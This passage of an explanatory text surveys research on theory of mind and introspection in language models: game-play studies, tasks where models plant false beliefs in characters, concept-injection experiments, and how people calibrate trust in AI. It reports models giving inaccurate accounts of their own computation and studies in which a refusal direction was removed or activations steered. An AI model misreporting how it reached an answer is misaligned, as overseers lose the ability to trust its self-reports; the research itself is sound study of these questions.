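In the stories so far, a model only had to answer questions about what someone else believes. In a game, it has to act on its own prediction of an opponent's move, while the opponent may be trying to predict the model's. The scoring gives both players a known goal, so a good move depends on both a belief and a desire, a combination that the questions about Alice and the taco truck did not test. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which introduces a platform for such games, adds that fixed stories cannot capture how players respond to each other over time.

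### Levels of reasoning

Take one round of rock-paper-scissors between two players who are both known to favour rock:

| Level | What the player expects | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since this player just follows habit | Rock |
| 1 | The opponent will play rock | Paper |
| 2 | The opponent expects my rock and will play paper | Scissors |
| 3 | The opponent expects my paper and will play scissors | Rock |

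*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explains that each level is the best reply to the one below it. Thinking further ahead doesn't always help. In rock-paper-scissors, a level-2 player, who plays scissors, loses to a level-0 player, who plays rock, so a good player has to work out the opponent's level and go exactly one higher. Levels 0 and 3 both play rock, so researchers need many rounds to identify a player's level.

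### Working, shirking and being inspected

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 251 people and 2,099 model agents on two games. Each agent was a separate run of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash or a DeepSeek chat model.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The people and models played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations.

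The researchers fitted three learning rules to each group's choices:

| Rule | Update after each round |
|---|---|
| Reward learning | *V* → *V* + *η*(*R* − *V*) |
| Fictitious play | *p* → *p* + *η*(*a* − *p*) |
| Influence play | *p* → *p* + *η*(*a* − *p*) + *κ*(*b* − *q*) |

A reward learner ignores the employer and adjusts the value *V* of an action towards the reward *R* it just brought. The other two rules estimate *p*, the probability that the employer will not inspect. Here *a* is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the last round and 0 if it did, *b* is 1 if the employee worked in that round and 0 otherwise, and *q* is how likely the employer thought the employee was to work. The learning rates *η* and *κ* set the size of each adjustment. Influence play has an extra term because the employer is learning too, and should be less likely to inspect next time if the employee works more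 than it expected.

Suppose *p* is 0.5, both learning rates are 0.2, and the employee has just worked and faced an inspection. Under fictitious play, *p* falls to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The study's formula for the value of working is 50 − 100*p*, which gives 10, so the employee should work again. Influence play adds a term for the employer's likely reaction. When *p* is 0.5, the model's *q* is 0.2, so this term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, which raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.56. The value of working is now −6, so the employee should shirk.

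The researchers also tried asking three of the models to predict the employer's choice before each move:

| Player | Average points per round | Best-fitting rule | Points when predicting first | Best-fitting rule when predicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Influence play | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reward learning | 27.8 | Influence play |
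| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reward learning | 25.1 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None better than a fixed rate of working | 22.4 | Influence play |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Asking for a prediction raised the scores of all three weaker models, but much of the gain can be explained by less predictable play. Without the prediction, DeepSeek worked in only 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, which made them easy to catch. With it, they worked in 40% and 47%. If a good choice earned 50 points and a bad one none, as the results suggest, a player who tossed a coin would average about 25. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse than chance, yet both models earned more than before.

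### Rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of opponent

For the second game, Sohail and colleagues programmed opponents that played rock-paper-scissors at level 0, 1 or 2. People played 40 rounds against every opponent, while each model agent played 40 rounds against only one. For the agents, the moves were called J, Q and Z because models tend to choose some of the usual names more often than others.

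GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. With each increase in the opponent's level of sophistication, GPT-5 gained 0.057 points per round, while people lost 0.032 and DeepSeek lost 0.233. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction halved its decline but made no significant difference to its overall score.

People's and DeepSeek's choices best fitted a rule called CHASE, in which a player keeps estimating the opponent's level and chooses its move accordingly. GPT-5's choices best fitted a similar rule with a simpler way of updating its confidence in each level. When DeepSeek predicted first, its choices best fitted fictitious play, so here the prediction led to simpler play.

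The researchers then used CHASE to estimate each player's level of reasoning from round to round. GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above each of the three opponents, as it should. People clearly did so against the level-0 opponent, only partly against level 1, and not against level 2.

The comparison favours GPT-5 in two ways. The models could see the last ten rounds in their instructions, whereas people had to remember them. People also had only three seconds to choose, while GPT-5 could reason at length before each move. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would make the comparison stronger. The estimated levels also call for caution. Sohail and colleagues had to leave out almost half of the rounds because no level was clearly the most likely, and players who more often reasoned at the right level did not score significantly higher.

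### What a fitted rule says about the player

The rule that best predicts a player's choices, out of several compared, may still predict them poorly. Reward learning fitted DeepSeek better than the alternatives did, but when the researchers let the fitted rule play by itself, it worked rather than shirked in 66% of rounds, compared with DeepSeek's 1%. Influence play passed this check for people. For GPT-5, it reproduced the points and the amount of work, but it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53%.

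As with Centaur, even accurate predictions don't show what the internal steps are. GPT-5 may have no activations that represent *p* or the opponent's level, and Sohail and colleagues couldn't look for them because the model is closed.

The level a study finds can also depend on the opponents and rules it uses. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) took data from 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play the same programs. They searched for simple programs that predicted each player's moves, rather than choosing the rules in advance. The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises computer programs.

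The selected programs described every player, human or model, as level 1, but they differed in how much detail they kept about the opponent. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 kept a table three times as large as theirs. If an opponent always cycles from rock to paper to scissors, counting what follows each move reveals the cycle, while simple counts only show that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help predict the next one.

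In the games, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the opponents' patterns sooner. People eventually won about as often as the models, perhaps because, according to the program that models their play, they also learned which of their own moves worked after each pair of moves.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because many of the 15 opponent programs followed fixed patterns, and level 1 reasoning is enough against those. But someone who read only one study would get a different impression of how deeply people and models reason than someone who read only the other. Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses and suggest testing them against a model's internal activity. In an open model, researchers could look for activations that encode the opponent's level, replace them with those from a game against a different opponent,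 and see whether the model's move changes to the best reply to that opponent.

Winning also doesn't require an accurate picture of the opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, 2026) tested play, prediction and belief tracking separately, and found that training could improve a model's play while its predictions of the opponent remained poor. GPT-5.4 made better predictions and choices when it was given correct beliefs about its opponent. Asking it to report its beliefs in more depth, or to keep its own notes, did not consistently improve its predictions. The model therefore seems better at using a belief about an opponent than at working one out from past moves.

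### Hints for a partner and not for a spy

In the word game Decrypto, players have to consider two other minds at once. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn Alice gets a code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". She wants Bob to guess the code and Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, to fail. Everyone then sees the code, so Eve gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit. Alice and Bob lose if Bob fails twice or Eve succeeds twice, and win if they survive eight turns.

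*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) compared language models with two simple programs that choose and interpret hints by how similar words are in meaning. Pairs of these programs did better than pairs of language models. The programs don't reason about anyone's mind, but partners that use the same word similarities already agree on what a hint means. When given hints written by people, the programs won none of the ten games.

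Human pairs won four of the ten games. When models took Bob's place and guessed from the same recorded hints, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking won 17% of the time and GPT-4o 3%. Ten games is a small sample, and the recorded hints put the models at a disadvantage because the human playing Alice could not adjust to their mistakes.

Models failed most clearly when they played Alice and had to predict Eve's guess. All but Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so only about half the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no basis for choosing among the 24 possible codes. Telling the models that Eve did not know the keywords didn't help. This looks like egocentric interference, since the models treated Eve as if she knew what they knew. If they expected Eve to guess the code, they should also have given different hints,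 but they did not act on their predictions.

These models are all older than GPT-5, so the results don't show how current models would do. The game also requires a player to set aside private information, unlike rock-paper-scissors, where both players see every move and neither has any private information.

### Making someone believe something

Another way to test whether a model can use its understanding of beliefs is to ask it to create a belief in someone else. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models and people such goals in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. In one example, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player can't talk to Olivia, only move people and objects. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then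 move the laptop to reception.

For every goal, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story that ended the same way and asked the models questions about it. These are the results for goals that involved a false belief:

| Player | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
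| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Of these four models, Gemini scored highest on the questions but achieved the fewest goals. Acting is harder partly because every part of a goal must be true at the end, so a model may understand Olivia's belief and still plan badly. GPT-5 was equally good at both, but often on different problems. It achieved 74 goals despite getting their questions wrong, and failed to achieve 62 goals despite answering their questions correctly.

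GPT-5 also beat people, though its success varied more between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show whether models and people used similar processes. The characters in their task go wherever the player sends them without considering the player's reasons, so the task doesn't test reasoning about an opponent who is thinking about the player.

### Whether better scores help users

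People might benefit from a model that is better at working out what they want. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in conversations, using four methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind stories. Two methods were based on instructions and two on further training. They left out one of the training methods for GPT-4o.

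None of the methods reliably improved results when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, coding or editing. In emotional-support conversations, the two instruction methods raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one of the two benchmarks. Llama's gains were smaller, and further training significantly lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem such as a job crisis and rank the replies from different versions of a model without knowing which was which. The participants had no significant preference for the versions with higher theory-of-mind scores. The original models may already have been good enough for these conversations, or the improvements may have been too small to notice. Gong and colleagues also note that the methods were mostly designed for fixed stories, whereas a user's goals can change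 during a conversation.

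## Asking a model what it is thinking

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than tracing its circuits or fitting rules to its moves, but the model's explanation can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones to get 15 and carrying the 1 to the tens, although its circuit has no carrying step.

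### Learning to do and learning to explain

The model learns to add and to explain addition from different text. Some training text contains "36 + 59 =" followed by "95", and training shifts the model's parameters towards whatever computation gives that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that models learn their own strategies in this way, and that developers can't easily read those strategies. Other training text contains people's explanations of how to add by carrying. To predict these explanations well, the model has to know what people say about addition, but it needs no information about its own computation, so this training doesn't reward an explanation for matching that computation.

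A child usually learns to carry and to describe carrying in the same lesson, so the child's explanation is more likely to be right.

A transformer's design doesn't rule out accurate explanations. While the model writes its reply, its attention heads can read the activations it computed for earlier tokens, including those it computed while doing the sum. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses these activations to describe itself.

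### People who name the wrong cause

People also give sincere but wrong explanations of what they did. The best-known evidence comes from a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. If so, an outsider who knew only the situation would give much the same explanation.

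In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

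Like the shoppers' reasons, Claude's account of carrying is what a well-informed outsider would guess. But people do have access to some of what happens in their minds. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and doubted mainly that they can observe the processes behind their judgments. Someone adding by columns has to hold the carried 1 in mind for a moment, and can therefore report it.

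Researchers still disagree about how far this access goes. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some researchers think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion.

### Knowing more than an outsider

Models can also be tested by comparing them with an outsider. If a model has privileged access to its own states, it should describe itself more accurately than another system that has seen the same evidence.

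In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a question would be odd or even. They trained a second model to predict the first from the same behavioural data. The first model still predicted itself better, so it seems to have used information that was not in the data. It may have worked out the answer it would give and then checked whether that was odd. This would require access to its own answer, but not the ability to observe how it reached that answer.

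*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a less favourable result from a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A classifier without access to a model's internal processing can also do surprisingly well on tests of whether the model knows its own activations. In one kind of test, researchers sort sentences into two groups using the model's activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Llama 3.1 8B can do this, but in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a simple classifier did just as well when given only the numbers representing the words, before any layer had processed them. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would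 get by always choosing the larger group.

### Concept injection

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, devised a test in which an outsider who sees only the text has nothing to go on. He changes the model's activations directly and asks whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure, called concept injection:

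1. **Find the concept.** Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a direction that stands for bread.
2. **Explain the experiment.** Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
3. **Inject.** Add the direction to the residual stream at one layer, while the model reads the question and replies.
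4. **Ask.** Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

If *h* is the list of numbers for a token at the chosen layer and *v* is the direction for bread, the injection replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. This is ordinary steering, except that the model is also asked an unusual question.

Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four criteria:

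| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | Claude 3.5 Haiku's "carried the 1" |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different description | "I am a transformer", repeated from training |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer its state by reading its own output | Noticing an obsession with bread after writing three sentences about it |
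| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it | "I am thinking about love", when the injection simply made "love" the likeliest next word |

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If injection pushes a model towards the word "love", the model could complete "I am thinking about" correctly with no knowledge of its own state. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices anything injected. The direction for love has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests an extra step in which the model registers that something has happened. He calls this indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

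A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the assistant models in public use reported one.

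The model usually failed to detect a weak injection, while a very strong one produced garbled text or text only about the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### What the controls exclude

Lindsey tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether the model says yes as an excuse to talk about the concept. He told it that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it needed no excuse, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

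The experiment depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model was aware of the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a test of choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. When he had also injected the direction for bread into the activations before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It therefore seems to check what it was representing beforehand, and not just whether the word fits the conversation. People in the photograph experiment often failed a similar check, even though no one had intervened on their brain activity.

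This experiment was most sensitive to an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

The control with unrelated questions may be weaker than it looks. Suppose that injection adds 3 to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", whatever the question. With invented starting values, the result would be:

| Question | Difference in logits | Probability of "yes" |
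|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 → −7 | 0.005% → 0.09% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 → +1 | 12% → 73% |

An experimenter who counted answers would see a large effect on the second question and none on the first. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, reports tests of this idea in 14 open models. In these tests, injection generally weakened confident answers, moving obvious noes towards yes and obvious yeses towards no. On average, it shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions.

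In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about yes-or-no answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They then asked questions that the model couldn't answer correctly through such a shift alone. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model could identify the sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two injections was stronger 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. Even this small model can therefore use information about a disturbance in its activations, whether or not its yes-or-no answers are reliable.

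### A learned habit of saying no

Whether a model reports an injection also depends on what else it has read. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about them, so the model had to rely on traces left in its earlier activations. Sometimes they added a document that explained how such traces could reach later tokens and summarised Lindsey's findings. The table gives each model's average accuracy on trials with and without an injection, for which guessing scores 50%:

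| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In the smaller Qwen model, the document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one. The same document made Llama perform worse than guessing. Any single measurement of how well a model introspects therefore depends partly on the prompt.

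Even when the Qwen model answered no, its provisional predictions in later layers favoured yes, and the last two or three layers then weakened this signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a likely cause in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Some of Gemma's features promote the answer "no" by default, and the paper calls these gates. A very large number of earlier features can suppress the gates, and an injection activates some of them. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal level during an injection, the share of injections that Gemma reported fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

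This mechanism involves more than some injected directions pushing the model towards "yes". A direction that pushes towards "yes" should push towards "no" when reversed. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection for both directions.

The gates develop mainly after the first stage of training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. OLMo, whose developers published its intermediate versions, became able to tell the difference when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

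Assistant training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, Gemma reported 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, but its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts the same way they learn to refuse harmful requests.

### Noticing something without knowing what

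A model's ability to detect an injected concept is largely separate from its ability to name it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported 54% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

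The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could partly read the injected concept, these guesses should have been related to it. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came up to 43 words in. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections as before. For injections in the later layers, though, it mentioned the concept much less often than before. Its correct answers may therefore come mostly from the continuing injection, which makes the concept's name more likely as the model writes.

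Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone really does notice that something is unusual and then makes up what it was. The results in *Introspection or entropy?* also fit this account. Models asked whether they detected a thought about oceans said yes about as often when the injected concept was unrelated, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans.

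The models may still hold more information than they report. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen a list of nine concepts, its later layers picked out "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, though never "cats" or "bread". But the researchers accept that this may only show that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them.

### Introspection or an alarm

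Models that detect only that something is unusual may not be observing their own states. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on the same trials. A general sensitivity to oddness, which might respond equally to a strange request, would therefore produce the same answers.

To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. A model that detects changes to its activations should not mistake this prompt for an injection, since the text shows where the concept came from.

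Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between an injection and nothing, but they also often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also failed.

These failures support the alarm reading for open models, but they don't rule out introspection. Someone who suddenly can't stop thinking about apples may notice the thought without knowing whether an advertisement or a brain stimulator caused it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could likewise represent its own state and be wrong about the source. Passing the test wouldn't establish introspection either, since a simple detector could learn to recognize injections. Singh's team wants evidence of a separate internal process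 that represents the first one, which is Lindsey's fourth criterion. The gates in Gemma don't yet provide this evidence, because an alarm would also need a circuit that turns off "no" whenever activations look unusual.

Outsiders can't run this test on Claude because they have no access to its activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments and repeated many of them on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. In his view, researchers with access to closed models now have to show that those models are different.

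### Which self-reports deserve weight

A model's self-report deserves weight to the extent that it would have changed if the model's internal state had. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 gives almost no information about its method, because a model that carried the one would have given the same account. The same is true of the richer descriptions in Lindsey's transcripts, such as the claim that an injected thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey could confirm that a thought had been injected and what it was about, but not what it was like.

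Reports of an injection carry more weight when the answer is yes than when it is no. Suppose that a researcher injects a concept on half of the trials, and a model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" is then always right. After a "no", the probability that there was an injection is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

which is hardly lower than the 50% before anyone asked. A "yes" is also less impressive outside the laboratory. A hundred trials without a false alarm can't exclude a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the model had that rate and something was wrong in only one conversation in a thousand, about 98% of its positive reports would be false.

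Models can sometimes describe their decisions accurately. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice. The models then reported these weights accurately, although no outsider could have guessed them from the situation. The models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves instead of observing the decision as it happened, but a user asking what influenced a choice would still get the right answer.

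Researchers could test explanations of arithmetic in a similar way, by training two copies of a model to add by different methods without describing either method. If both copies then described their method as carrying the 1, their explanations would still come from schoolbook accounts of addition.

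## Trust and calibration: when people expect a model to fail as a person would

Users can't rely on a model's account of how it works, so they mostly judge it by its answers. Someone who has watched a model solve a difficult integral will probably trust it to work out a percentage. This inference is usually safe with people, because almost everyone who can do integrals learned percentages first, but it is safe with a model only if the same tasks are hard for people and models.

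### Why hard successes impress people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the inference with a simple model, similar to the ones examiners use for standardised tests. Each solver has a single level of ability, and each problem has a single level of difficulty. Here is an example with invented chances of success:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solver | 95% | 60% |
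| Weak solver | 80% | 15% |

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak. If she solves the hard problem, the probability that she is strong rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%. Solving the easy problem raises it only to 54%. Failing the hard problem lowers it to 32%, and failing the easy one to 20%.

This reasoning is sound if the difficulties are right. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people use human difficulties for AI as well, which they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task to have for an AI is

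expected difficulty = *λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI)

where *λ* runs from 0, for no projection, to 1.

To test this, they gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. This was in August 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person:

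| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for another person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Estimate for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They also learned from its results as the model predicts. The researchers estimate that seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 80% of people fail raised expectations by about 11 points more than seeing it solve one that 10% fail.

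Dreyfuss and Raux treat this as a reasonable first guess rather than a bias, since someone who knows little about how an AI works has to start somewhere. But people can keep a wrong first guess despite a lot of evidence. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, although an earlier, larger sample also showed less of this overuse with the black box.

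### A chatbot that answers the wrong question

The two researchers also ran a field test with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey matches each question to one in a stored list and shows an answer that people have already checked. Its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person is much more likely to make the first mistake.

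In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw five real conversations with a chatbot called Dewey, the last two of which contained useless answers. Half the participants saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. Trust in Dewey fell 75% more among those who saw the stranger mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of this group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group. Few people in either group used Dewey in the next three weeks, but the share was again lower among those who had seen the stranger mistakes (1.3%, compared with 3.3%).

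A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem confused or inattentive. Dewey's software measures similarity between texts in its own way, so a strange mismatch doesn't necessarily mean its other answers are bad. Users rate most of those answers as very useful.

### How a better model can do worse

People also generalise between subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. The judgments were consistent enough for a program to predict, and the researchers call the pattern behind them the human generalisation function. Dreyfuss and Raux report that people in this study generalised from mathematics to physics, for example, but not to literature.

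The study found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes mattered a lot. The models it tested are now old. To illustrate the finding with invented numbers, suppose a weak model fails so often that people trust it with only 100 simple questions, and it gets 95 right. A stronger model answers some hard questions correctly, so people trust it with 1,000 questions that look easier than those, and it gets 900 right. The stronger model is more capable, but its error rate on the questions people give it is 10%, twice the weaker model's 5%.

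### Whether the mismatch persists

Newer studies suggest that whether models and people find the same problems hard depends on the subject. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between how hard people rate competition mathematics problems and how often models solve them, so the ratings predict models' success moderately well. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's and models' scores across 19 combinations of task and language, and 0.47 for GPT-5 alone. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between human and model difficulty in most of the datasets it examined. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, most measures of human difficulty were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with model difficulty.

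Models themselves aren't good at predicting what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions are for students correlated at only 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of a Brazilian national exam in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were.

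It is less certain that people still react badly when an AI fails at something easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be did fall slightly more after easy errors.

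Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may care less about whether a tool's errors match their expectations than about whether they can see the pattern in those errors. Everyone knows what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the tool failed at one end. It usually isn't easy to see in ordinary use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in wording or format can make a model fail where it had succeeded, and that users can't see in advance where its weak spots are.

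### Calibration

If users can't predict where a model will fail, the model could warn them by stating how confident it is. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches the actual rate of being right, so that out of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups *B* by confidence and calculate

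ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |average confidence in *B* − share correct in *B*|

where |*B*| is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total number. Here are three invented models that each get 60 out of 100 questions right:

| Model | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 answers, 60 right | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers, 45 right; 30% on 50 answers, 15 right | 0 | 0.81 |
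| C | 95% on 60 answers, 45 right; 50% on 40 answers, 15 right | 0.17 | 0.69 |

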